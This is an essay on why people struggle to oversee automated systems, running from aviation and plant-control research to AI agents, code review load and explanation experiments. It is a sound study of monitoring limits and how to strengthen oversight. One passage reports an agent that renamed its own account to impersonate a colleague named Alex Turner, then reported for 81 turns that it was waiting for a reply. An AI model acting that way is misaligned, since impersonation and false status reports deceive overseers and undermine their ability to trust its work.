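# Why people struggle to oversee automated systems: limits of capacity, attention and attitude

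## What a person is asked to do when a machine does the work

In human oversight of automation, a machine carries out a task while a person watches for faults and steps in when something goes wrong. Airline pilots work this way for much of a flight, while the autopilot steers. Operators in power station control rooms also do this, as do caseworkers who sign off the output of software that assesses welfare claims, and programmers who approve the actions of AI systems that write code. Engineers have called such a person an operator, a monitor or a supervisor; the word "overseer" covers all of them.

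Human factors, the branch of psychology and engineering concerned with how people work with machines, has studied overseers since the mid-twentieth century, first in aviation and later in shipping, driving and industrial plants. Its findings are mostly discouraging. Overseers miss faults they are supposed to catch, experts miss them about as often as novices, and training helps less than one might hope.

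### The tasks that remain

Automating a task seldom removes the person from it. A pilot who flies by hand constantly makes small corrections and feels the result of each one within seconds. With the autopilot engaged, the pilot stops making these corrections, and the job becomes monitoring, diagnosing faults, taking over and planning for what might fail.

Monitoring means comparing what the system does with what it should be doing. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, give the example of a pilot checking fuel. The aircraft is 100 miles from its destination and flying at 200 miles an hour, so it has half an hour left to fly. It burns 100 gallons an hour, so it needs 50 gallons, but only 40 remain. No single instrument shows anything wrong, so the pilot finds the problem only by doing the calculation.

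The person must next diagnose the problem, and a wrong diagnosis can be worse than none. In March 1979 a Swift Aire Lines Nord 262 took off from Los Angeles with a device that senses a loss of engine power and automatically feathers the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air. The device was meant to keep crews from shutting down the wrong engine in an emergency. A broken hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism caused it to feather the right propeller, although the right engine had lost no power. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was still driving the aircraft, and people died when the plane ditched in the Pacific.

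A person who takes over from a machine needs the skills of the old job and has to use them under worse conditions. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explains that when experienced operators of industrial processes change a setting by hand, they make very few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level, while beginners overshoot and the process swings back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argues that because an overseer usually takes over when something has already gone wrong, that person needs more skill and a lighter load than average. Sometimes a simple process can shut itself down instead, but a person or a machine has to stabilise an aircraft in flight first.

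Planning for faults means working out in advance what to do about failures, including those that nobody has listed. Written procedures cannot cover every failure, so employers rely on the overseer to handle the rest. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to supply intelligence. Simulators help, but no instructor can program a fault that nobody has thought of. Instructors can instead teach a general strategy for working through unfamiliar problems.

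A few terms make it possible to say how well all this works. Take an invented benefits office in which software decides 1,000 claims a day and one overseer can reverse any decision. The software's reliability is the share of cases it handles correctly: at 98 percent, it gets 20 claims wrong each day. The overseer's catch rate is the share of those failures that the overseer detects and stops. At 60 percent, 12 wrong decisions get corrected and 8 go out to claimants. In general, with N cases, reliability r and catch rate c, the number of the machine's errors that get through is

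N × (1 − r) × (1 − c).

The number of wrong decisions that go out depends on both the software's reliability and the overseer's catch rate. If the office buys better software that is 99 percent reliable, but the overseer's catch rate drops to 20 percent, 8 wrong decisions still go out every day.

An overseer can get a high catch rate by objecting to everything, so the rate means little without a count of false alarms, which are reports of a fault where there is none. Suppose the overseer wrongly reverses 5 percent of the 980 correct decisions. The overseer then adds 49 errors and corrects 12, so the office would make fewer errors with no overseer. Warning devices give false alarms too. In 1976 the crew of a Texas International DC-9 at Denver felt the control column shake, the signal that a stall is near, just as the aircraft reached the speed for lifting its nose. The aircraft's speed and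 attitude were normal, but the crew abandoned the takeoff and ran off the end of the runway.

### How the idea took shape, 1951 to 1983

Doubts about people's ability to monitor machines predate the computers they now watch. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, ten psychologists considered how to divide the work of air traffic control between people and machines (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951). In their view, men are "extremely poor monitors of machines", and designers might do well to give the monitoring to machines instead. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, expected readers to dispute this view but thought research could settle the matter.

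By the 1970s, experiments had produced conflicting results on whether people notice faults sooner when they control a system or when they only watch it. In one experiment by the engineer Laurence Young, people who only watched a control task took two to five times as long to notice a change in the system as people who were steering. But in a simulated landing run by A. R. Ephrath, people noticed faults sooner, and missed fewer, on the axis that the autopilot was flying. There are reasons to expect either result. Someone who steers knows what inputs went in and can feel through the hand that the system has begun to respond differently. But steering also takes effort, and a skilled person may correct for a fault so smoothly that the display never shows it.

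Wickens and Kessel (1977) tried to settle the disagreement in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, a technical report that became a journal paper in 1979. Five students in basic flight training used a hand controller to keep a cursor on a moving target. In half of the trials, the tracking was done by a simulated autopilot that the experimenters had tuned to be about as accurate as the student. Now and then the computer changed how the cursor responded, so that the controller went from mainly setting its speed to mainly setting its acceleration. Students had to pull a trigger when they noticed the change, and a response within six seconds counted as a hit.

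Students noticed failures considerably faster when they were steering than when they were watching, but slightly less accurately. With no second task, the five students caught on average about 48 percent of the failures while steering and about 69 percent while watching. They raised false alarms in roughly 12 and 14 percent, respectively, of the six-second intervals in which nothing had failed. Wickens and Kessel judged steering the better mode overall because the gain in speed was large and consistent, while the loss of accuracy, once they had allowed for false alarms, was small and clear in only three of the five students. Later writers tend to leave out the raw figures. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute to Bainbridge's paper of that name, reports simply that people in control detected failures better, which oversimplifies the data.

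A follow-up supports the simpler version more strongly. In the first experiment the same students both steered and watched, so what they learned by steering could have helped them as monitors. Kessel and Wickens's *The Internal Model* used separate groups. The people who steered were faster and more accurate, and the gap on a combined score was roughly five times as large as in the first experiment. In a second session, people who had previously steered became better monitors than people new to monitoring, whereas those who had previously monitored gained nothing from the extra experience. People seem to learn much more about how a system behaves by controlling it than by watching it. Neither experiment can show the effects of boredom or misplaced trust, though, since a failure occurred about every thirty seconds.

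Wiener and Curry studied the problem outside the laboratory, in aviation. Cheap microprocessors had made it possible to automate most of what pilots did, and they argued that the main question was now whether to do so. They collected accounts of accidents, the best known of which happened in December 1972. The crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami were busy with a landing-gear light that had not come on. They did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and that the aircraft was sinking in a slow spiral, even though an altitude alert sounded in the cockpit, and the aircraft crashed in the Everglades.

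They also drew a still-useful distinction between automating control and automating monitoring. An autopilot takes over control and leaves the pilot to monitor the computer, while a ground-proximity warning takes over monitoring, so that in effect the computer monitors the pilot. Designers can automate either one without the other. Much of the rest of their paper lists open questions: how quickly unused skills decay, whether automation makes people less alert, why people fail to respond to alarms, and whether moderately reliable equipment might be the most dangerous kind.

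Investigators found that operator error was a cause of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. After the accident, managers, designers and regulators called for removing human operators from such systems altogether. Strauch, a retired investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, counts Bainbridge's paper among the works that explained why this would make things worse. The paper's main text fills less than four pages of a control engineering journal, and about 1,800 scholarly works had cited it by late 2016.

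Bainbridge identifies two problems with designers trying to remove the operator from a system because they consider people unreliable. Designers make errors too, and an operator then has to live with them. More importantly, designers can automate only what they know how to specify. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of other tasks, including the rare and urgent cases, for which nobody has planned much support. The paper's central irony is that the more advanced a control system is, "the more crucial may be the contribution of the human operator".

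Automation also erodes what operators need to make that contribution. Their manual timing gets worse, and their knowledge of the process fades because people recall best what they use often. Operators who ran a plant by hand used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An overseer who has to act at once lacks that feel and must decide on very little information. Even monitoring may be too much to ask, since the machine is there because it makes better decisions than the person now checking it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely need to intervene, may need the largest investment in training people.

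Bainbridge argued from what psychologists knew about skill, memory and attention, without reporting a new experiment, and qualified the central claim with "may". Bainbridge also argued that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and predicted that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

### The control problem and its four parts

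In 2019, a group of researchers writing about machine learning named this pattern the control problem. They define it as the tendency of a person in charge of a reliable automated system to become complacent, rely on it too much, or grow too unsure of their own judgement to contradict it. (In writing on AI alignment, the phrase usually refers to how people could keep control of a system far more intelligent than they are.) The researchers separated four difficulties that were mixed together in Bainbridge's paper. The capacity problem is that the overseer lacks the speed, time or knowledge to judge what the system does. The attentional problem is that nobody can concentrate for long on a system in which almost nothing happens. The attitudinal problem, which Bainbridge only touched on, is that the overseer believes the system is reliable and so checks it too little or follows it too readily.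 The currency problem is skill loss ("currency" as in a pilot's licence being current).

An overseer can miss the same error for quite different reasons, which are worth keeping apart. Suppose the software at the benefits office wrongly refuses a claim from a self-employed decorator because it has treated a one-off payment for materials as monthly income. The overseer lets the refusal through, and the decorator gets no money.

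Suppose first that the overseer has to review all 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, which leaves just under 29 seconds for each. Finding the mistake means going through a year of bank statements, and nobody can do that in half a minute, however careful or suspicious they are. Or suppose the overseer has plenty of time but was never taught how the rules treat business expenses. Both are failures of capacity that more time or more knowledge would have prevented.

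Even with a short list of doubtful refusals, ample time for each and a good grasp of the rules, an overseer's attention can lapse. Suppose the decorator's claim comes up after two hours in which every refusal has been correct, and the overseer looks at the payment in the file without taking it in. A break before that claim would have prevented the lapse.

In another version the overseer is rested, well informed and in no hurry. But they have not seen the software make a mistake for six months and have come to think it doesn't make any, so they don't open the file. They lacked an accurate idea of how reliable the software is. If the office had told its staff that an audit finds about 20 wrong decisions in every 1,000, the overseer would have had a reason to open the file.

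Finally, imagine an overseer who reviews the claim carefully and was once good at deciding such claims by hand, but last did so four years ago. The overseer reads the statements, stops at the payment, half remembers a rule about materials, and lets the refusal stand. Like the untaught overseer, this one lacks the knowledge when it is needed, but only because it faded through disuse. Deciding a few claims by hand every week would have preserved it.

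In each version, the remedies for the other three would not have helped. A break doesn't help an overseer who doesn't know the expenses rule, and a warning about error rates doesn't help one who has too little time. The wrong refusal looks the same in all four cases, so to choose the right remedy, someone who investigates a real miss has to find out what the overseer looked at, for how long, and what the overseer believed and knew at the time.

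In practice, these difficulties rarely occur alone, because each tends to bring on others. Someone who cannot follow how the software reaches its decisions must judge it mostly by its track record, and a good record builds trust. A lack of capacity thus shapes attitude, which in turn affects attention. Overseers with several duties tend to neglect the automated one, and the 2019 group argue that this stems from belief rather than simple distraction, because people let other work draw them away only when they think the machine can safely be left alone. On that view, they would not neglect a plainly unreliable system in the same way.

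An overseer who rarely steps in loses skill through lack of practice, and is then less able to judge whether to step in. The transfer result of Kessel and Wickens supports this, since people who had spent time at the controls were better at detecting failures later, when they were only watching. Wiener and Curry quote an airline training manager who had seen something similar in good first officers. After as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011, they showed "inactivity or complacency" when they went back to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains, and the airline doubled their enroute training time. The manager's phrase covers both skill and attitude, and an observer may be unable to tell which declined first.

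### Deep-learning systems and AI agents

The autopilots and plant controllers of the 1980s followed rules that engineers had written, whereas a deep-learning system is trained on examples. Its core is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers arranged in layers. The input, such as a claim form, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies these by its own numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes them on, until the last layer produces an output. During training, a program runs the network on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the network's numbers slightly to shrink the gap. Large networks contain billions of these numbers, and an engineer can print them all out and still not find where a rule about business expenses would be. The network's errors also differ from human ones. An experienced manager knows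 roughly where a tired caseworker will slip, but a network may get a difficult claim right and then fail an easy one because of a detail no person would have thought relevant, such as a phrase that happened to be common in past refusals.

Many of these systems produce text that reads equally well whether it is right or wrong. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Wiener and Curry had already described an autopilot that didn't. It disengaged so gently on a Boeing 707 cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic that the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it. Fluent text can hide a failure in a similar way. The difficulty grows with AI agents, deep-learning systems that carry out a task in many steps by using tools such as files, programs and websites. The network chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the network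 as input for the next action, perhaps hundreds of times. In the benefits office, an agent might open the claim, search the tax records, calculate the entitlement and write to the claimant. If it takes the wrong person's tax record, it can do every later step flawlessly and still give the overseer a polite, well-argued letter of refusal based on that record.

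## Capacity: why a person may be unable to check the machine's decisions

An overseer can read an AI agent's polite, well-argued letter of refusal in a minute, but needs far longer to find out that the agent opened the wrong tax record. For some systems, nobody could do the equivalent check at all. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that being unable to check a machine's decisions can make the overseer's job impossible. Her argument doesn't depend on the overseer being bored, trusting or out of practice, so if it is right, even an ideal overseer would fail in such cases.

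### The impossible-task argument

It has four steps:

1. When designers can specify a decision fully, a computer makes it faster than a person can, takes more dimensions into account and applies more exact criteria.
2. A person therefore cannot check, while the system is running, that the computer is following its rules. The person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.
3. The company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions.
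4. The overseer's judgement is therefore not good enough to settle which of the computer's decisions to accept.

A controller in a chemical plant might set forty valves every second, using two hundred temperature and pressure readings. An engineer cannot repeat the calculation in that time. The engineer may notice a valve opening wider than anyone would have opened it by hand, but that could be a fault or the kind of improvement the company bought the controller to make.

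Bainbridge's point applies only when a machine is used because human judgement is inadequate, and often that isn't the reason. Companies also automate to save time and money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, names faster execution and some lower costs as the benefits of automated trading in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In the benefits office, caseworkers decided claims competently before the software arrived, and an overseer with the file and half an hour could still do so, so lack of time is the only obstacle.

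The point about fully specified decisions does not apply to deep-learning systems, because nobody writes out their rules. An engineer in 1983 could stop a controller and work through its program on paper. The overseer of a deep-learning system has no rules to check it against, however much time there is, and may only be able to judge whether the output looks acceptable.

Bainbridge also inferred that people who cannot make a decision well cannot tell whether someone else has made it well, but that doesn't always follow. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone who can do long multiplication can check that 89 × 97 = 8,633.

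Overseers can also look for errors without checking every decision. An office that cannot review 1,000 claims a day can pick 50 at random and examine each one properly. If the software gets 2 percent of claims wrong, the sample will contain one error on average. If a bad update pushes the error rate to 10 percent, the sample will contain about five, and the chance that it contains none is roughly half a percent. A manager can also see from the totals that refusals have doubled since Monday, without opening a file. These methods can reveal that the software has gone wrong, but they do little for most of the people affected, since about 95 percent of the day's wrong decisions fall outside the sample.

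### A proof of 17 million lines

A recent mathematical proof is a good test of the argument. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, found a proof with the company's AI, Claude, and published it on 20 November 2026. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for more than 160 years, so human judgement had plainly been inadequate. The proof ran to 17 million lines. At ten seconds a line, someone reading eight hours every day would need about 16 years to read it.

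The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct. Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a program can check every step against the rules of logic, and Mathlib is its shared library of mathematics. A person could in theory check the steps by hand, as *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains, but there are so many that mathematicians generally leave it to a computer. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checking program accepted the whole proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and another in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, each on a large machine.

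Someone still has to trust the checking programs. Bainbridge pointed out that if a computer can work out what a process should be doing, it can also do the monitoring, but the operator then needs a way to know that this computer is working. Lean's developers have an unusually good answer to this problem. Lean accepts a proof only after a small core program, the kernel, has checked it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that there was a short spike in bugs found in the kernel and other checkers. Developers responded by writing more checkers, since different programs are unlikely to share the same bug. Breitner also wrote a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

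People still had to confirm that the theorem was the right one. A checker can establish that a proof proves the statement in the file, but not that this statement is what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The two can easily differ. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version also allows 0, which Lean counts among the natural numbers, and 0 + 0 = 0.

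The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a proof assistant, is one line long. It states that wherever the zeta function equals zero, except at the negative even numbers and 1, the real part of its input is one half. An early version left out the exception for 1. The mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg spotted the omission, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, an anonymous guide to the statement. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere. If Lean's arbitrary value at 1 had been 0, the formal statement would have been trivially false. The omission did no harm because that value happens not to be 0.

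Bainbridge was right that no person could follow the machine's work step by step. But people still had very good reason to accept the result, because programs had checked it against an exact standard and people had to judge only a single line.

That remainder can be much larger. The formal statement of another theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the part that defines the sporadic groups. The post also covers 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but someone who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

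### Why most decisions have no such standard

Computers can check proofs because mathematicians have agreed exactly what counts as a valid step and the file contains everything the checker needs. Welfare claims can't be checked this way, because benefit rules use vague words like "reasonable" and a claim form alone can't show whether a decorator's payment was really for materials.

Computer code falls in between. Programmers can run automatic tests on it, but the tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers who use software agents take passing tests as a sign that the code is correct, use the agent's plan as a guide to what it did, and skim the rest. The paper treats these habits as necessary adaptations to complex systems, and they probably are. They also resemble what Bainbridge described, a person deciding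 whether the output looks acceptable.

Without a formal standard, checking an answer can take nearly as much work as producing it. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on audits of hospital records. One audit question is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to establish the patient's usual level of creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys clear), find the time of the scan, follow the later measurements, check whether the patient was already on dialysis and apply the clinical criteria. To be sure that a "no" is correct, a clinician must repeat most of this work. The agents have to cite their evidence, which makes a "yes" quicker to confirm, but a clinician can't tell from the citations what an agent overlooked.

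Bainbridge cited an early example of this problem, a study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse when a computer helped the operator. The operator still made the decisions, so checking the computer only added work.

### Too fast: Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In automated trading, even people who see at once that something is wrong may not have time to stop it. Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router's servers still held the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

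In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting in each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a counter to stop it.

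Over about 45 minutes, the fault turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

As soon as the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring tool didn't display limits, raised no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from. Technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off Power Peg on those servers as well.

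The total was enough to show that something was wrong, so nobody had to inspect 1,500 trades a second. But staff lacked the time to work out the cause, and at that speed a wrong guess was very expensive. A program could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, or stopped trading when the firm exceeded its financial limits, in seconds. The SEC faulted Knight for having neither of these automatic controls.

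People could also have prevented the loss earlier, when they had time to think. The regulator concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have found the missed server. Between about 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system also sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

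Bainbridge argued that industrial plants need a reliable automatic response to any failure that unfolds within seconds, whatever it costs. If nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she concluded that the plant should not exist.

### Too much: the arithmetic of review

AI agents work far more slowly than a trading router, and a person can often judge any one of their actions. But there may be too many of them. Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a proper review of each takes 30 seconds. The overseer gets through 120 an hour, or 20 percent. If the overseer recognises 60 percent of the errors among the actions reviewed, and errors are spread evenly, the catch rate is 0.20 × 0.60, or 12 percent. With n actions an hour, t seconds for each review and a share d of errors recognised, the catch rate c is

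c = d × min(1, 3,600 / (n × t)).

The "min" is there because nobody can review more than 100 percent of the actions. Training that raised recognition from 60 to 90 percent would lift the catch rate only from 12 to 18 percent, and giving the same person a second agent to watch would cut it from 12 to 6 percent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than their overseers can review. An overseer who spent only six seconds on each action would see all 600, but would catch more errors than before only if they could still recognise more than 12 percent of them at that pace.

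Choosing what to review helps more. If a filter put half of all errors among the 120 actions the overseer looks at, the catch rate would rise to 30 percent. The hospital-audit study shows how much this can matter. Each agent stated its confidence in its answer, and the researchers calculated how many cases a clinician would have to review for the two together to reach 76 percent reliability. Two of the 16 systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. The first needed human review of 39.2 percent of cases and the second only 29.6 percent, presumably because the cases sent for review contained more of the second system's mistakes. The target still allowed almost a quarter of the final answers to be wrong. The figures also depend on what Chatrath and colleagues assumed about the clinicians, because reviewers who miss errors would have to see more cases.

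Reviewing actions one by one can also miss mistakes that only make sense as part of a sequence. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. An overseer who checked a random fifth of those steps would mostly have seen these reports.

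The same researchers studied 95 failed runs, using Claude to read and label the records. The error typically entered about 18 percent of the way through, long before anything visibly went wrong. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. A person who read everything might have caught many of these errors, but some records are very long. The researchers left out seven records longer than 200,000 characters, reasoning that neither a person nor a model reads that much in one pass.

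Software companies now deal with this load every day. Programmers usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before the changes join the shared code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which used data on more than 100,000 developers, found that AI tools up to and including autonomous agents raised coding activity by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. The paper attributes the difference to human bottlenecks. Review seems to be an important one. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey in which 45 percent of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, though the survey's sponsor sells AI code review and so benefits from that answer. Such tools may not clear the queue. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven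 Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Developers who used AI reviewers liked them but had as much trouble keeping up as everyone else, according to Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026).

Volume may not be the whole explanation. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) summarises work by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who followed 718 firms that adopted coding agents. Reviewers came to ask for nearly twice as many changes per pull request, while the pull requests stayed the same size. That suggests worse drafts, although some firms may also have tightened their approval rules after outages. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found a smaller difference, with AI-written code going through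 11.8 percent more rounds of review than human-written code.

Some teams skip the review. In public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that AI agents' pull requests went through faster than people's in every month studied, and more often without any review. The unreviewed share fell steadily over the period, so the teams seem to be adapting. Some of the unreviewed changes may have been too simple to need much checking.

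### Too little knowledge

More time and staff don't help if the overseer doesn't know what a correct decision would look like. Bainbridge gave the example of batch production, where temperatures and pressures have to follow a set path over several hours. A reading that is right at noon may be wrong at one o'clock, so the overseer needs special training or a display that shows the correct path. The company can provide the training or display because somebody knows the correct path.

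Only 26 percent of the people in the survey Kerner describes were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A reviewer puzzled by a colleague's code can ask the colleague why it works that way, but when an agent wrote the code, perhaps nobody on the team knows.

In the hardest cases, nobody has the knowledge needed to check a decision. A network may find a pattern in medical scans that no doctor has noticed, and a doctor looking at a single scan cannot tell whether the pattern is a discovery or a quirk of the training data. The doctor can wait and see which patients fall ill, just as people can judge a weather forecast by the next day's weather without understanding the model behind it. This tests the system over many cases, but it comes too late to correct the decision at hand. It also works only if the outcome becomes known. If a benefits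 office wrongly refuses someone who never appeals, the office may never learn of the mistake.

### Making the machine go at a human pace

Bainbridge concluded that if a person has to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must make them "using methods and criteria, and at a rate, which the operator can follow", even if another method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace back through its steps to find where the disagreement begins.

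To let one overseer review every action, the company in the example would have to slow its agent from 600 actions an hour to 120, losing four-fifths of its speed. The catch rate would rise from 12 to 60 percent. Coding tools that ask the user to approve each action make a similar trade-off. The agent would lose less speed if it stopped only before actions that nobody can undo, such as making a payment, and the overseer reviewed the rest afterwards. That also suits people better, since Bainbridge thought they were impressive problem solvers when not under time pressure. But somebody has to decide in advance which actions are serious enough to stop for, and they might not have included renaming an account.

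A company can easily slow a deep-learning system down, but making it use methods that a person can follow is much harder, because its training may not have produced anything like a caseworker's reasoning. Researchers have tried using software to explain a network's decisions, and have tested whether the explanations help people catch its mistakes. A company can also choose a simpler program with written rules and accept that it will get more cases wrong. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the overseer would catch enough of the extra errors to make up for them.

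## Whether explanations let people check a neural network

An engineer can't tell why a neural network refused the decorator's claim even by watching it work. The network's basic unit is the neuron, which adds up a set of weighted inputs and passes on a single value. The engineer can print the value of every neuron for that claim and reproduce the refusal exactly, but the values aren't labelled with what they represent.

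One remedy is to feed the network many inputs and note what each neuron responds to, but the results are often confusing. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two neurons in the image classifier ResNet50. Neuron 1929 responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and neuron 1506 to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. If a neuron in the benefits software responded to both one-off payments and forms with a missing date, the engineer couldn't tell from a high value which of them had mattered. Such mixtures arise partly because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, so some neurons represent several concepts. Some of these apparent mixtures may also be single concepts that people have no words for, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings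 of networks.

Overseers who cannot read the network itself can still get an explanation of its output, in one of several forms.

### What an explanation would have to do

Suppose an overseer accepts a share a of the machine's right decisions and a share b of its wrong ones. The overseer then catches a share 1 − b of the wrong decisions and mistakenly rejects a share 1 − a of the right ones. An explanation that merely persuades the overseer raises both a and b, so the overseer catches fewer errors. An explanation that improves the overseer's judgement widens the gap between a and b. To do that, the explanation has to look different when the machine is wrong, and the overseer has to notice the difference in the time available.

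Software can highlight the parts of the input that most influenced the output, for instance by hiding each part in turn and measuring how much the output changes. To catch the mistake on the decorator's claim, the overseer would need the software to highlight the payment for materials, and would need to know that this payment isn't income. Highlighting can't reveal a mistake caused by missing evidence, such as a receipt that nobody scanned.

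A company can also replace the network, or approximate it, with a formula that has few enough terms for a person to follow. The overseer then has to spot what the formula leaves out in the case at hand. An approximation also has to match what the network did in that case.

To be useful, a confidence figure only has to be lower for wrong decisions than for right ones. It doesn't show what the mistake is, but it can direct the overseer's time to doubtful cases, as it did in the hospital audits. Overseers still miss mistakes that have high confidence figures. Finally, a language model can write out its reasoning, which helps if the mistake shows up in the text and the overseer finds it.

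### Simple models and highlighted words

Some of the most careful experiments predate today's language models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, but only some participants could see how the formula worked, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom.

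The researchers had invented one apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula didn't account for this unusual combination and added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so its price was far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula's workings corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The same happened in a second experiment with prices closer to the US median. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the formula, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth experiment, but not among people who also saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. The message made people correct the price more, whether or not they could see the workings.

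Showing people a formula's workings therefore need not do harm. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers drew attention away from the apartment itself. Their evidence on large mistakes comes from members of the public pricing a few odd apartments. For a less extreme apartment with two bathrooms, seeing the workings made no significant difference to how far people departed from the formula's price. Being able to read the formula did help the researchers, who found its weakness that way and so knew what sort of apartment to invent. They had time to study the formula, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another.

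Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at a problem with earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In those studies the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one, on fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1 percent of the time, people with the AI 74.6 percent, and the AI alone 87.0 percent. Anything that made people agree more would have raised their score, even if they never caught a mistake. (A later meta-analysis of human-AI combinations also found that, on average, they did worse than the better of the two alone.)

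Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as a person. In all, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law-school admission test. The main experiment had about 100 people in each group. Every group with AI help saw the AI's answer and a confidence figure, and some also saw highlighted words or, for the law-school questions, a short explanation written by an expert. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence figure were right 89 percent of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words were right 88 percent of the time. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

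That average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law-school questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, people did about 5 percent better on the AI's mistakes with an explanation than with the confidence figure alone. Most people could recognise those mistakes without help, and participants may have learned to rely on the AI less after seeing a few.

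### Trials with language models

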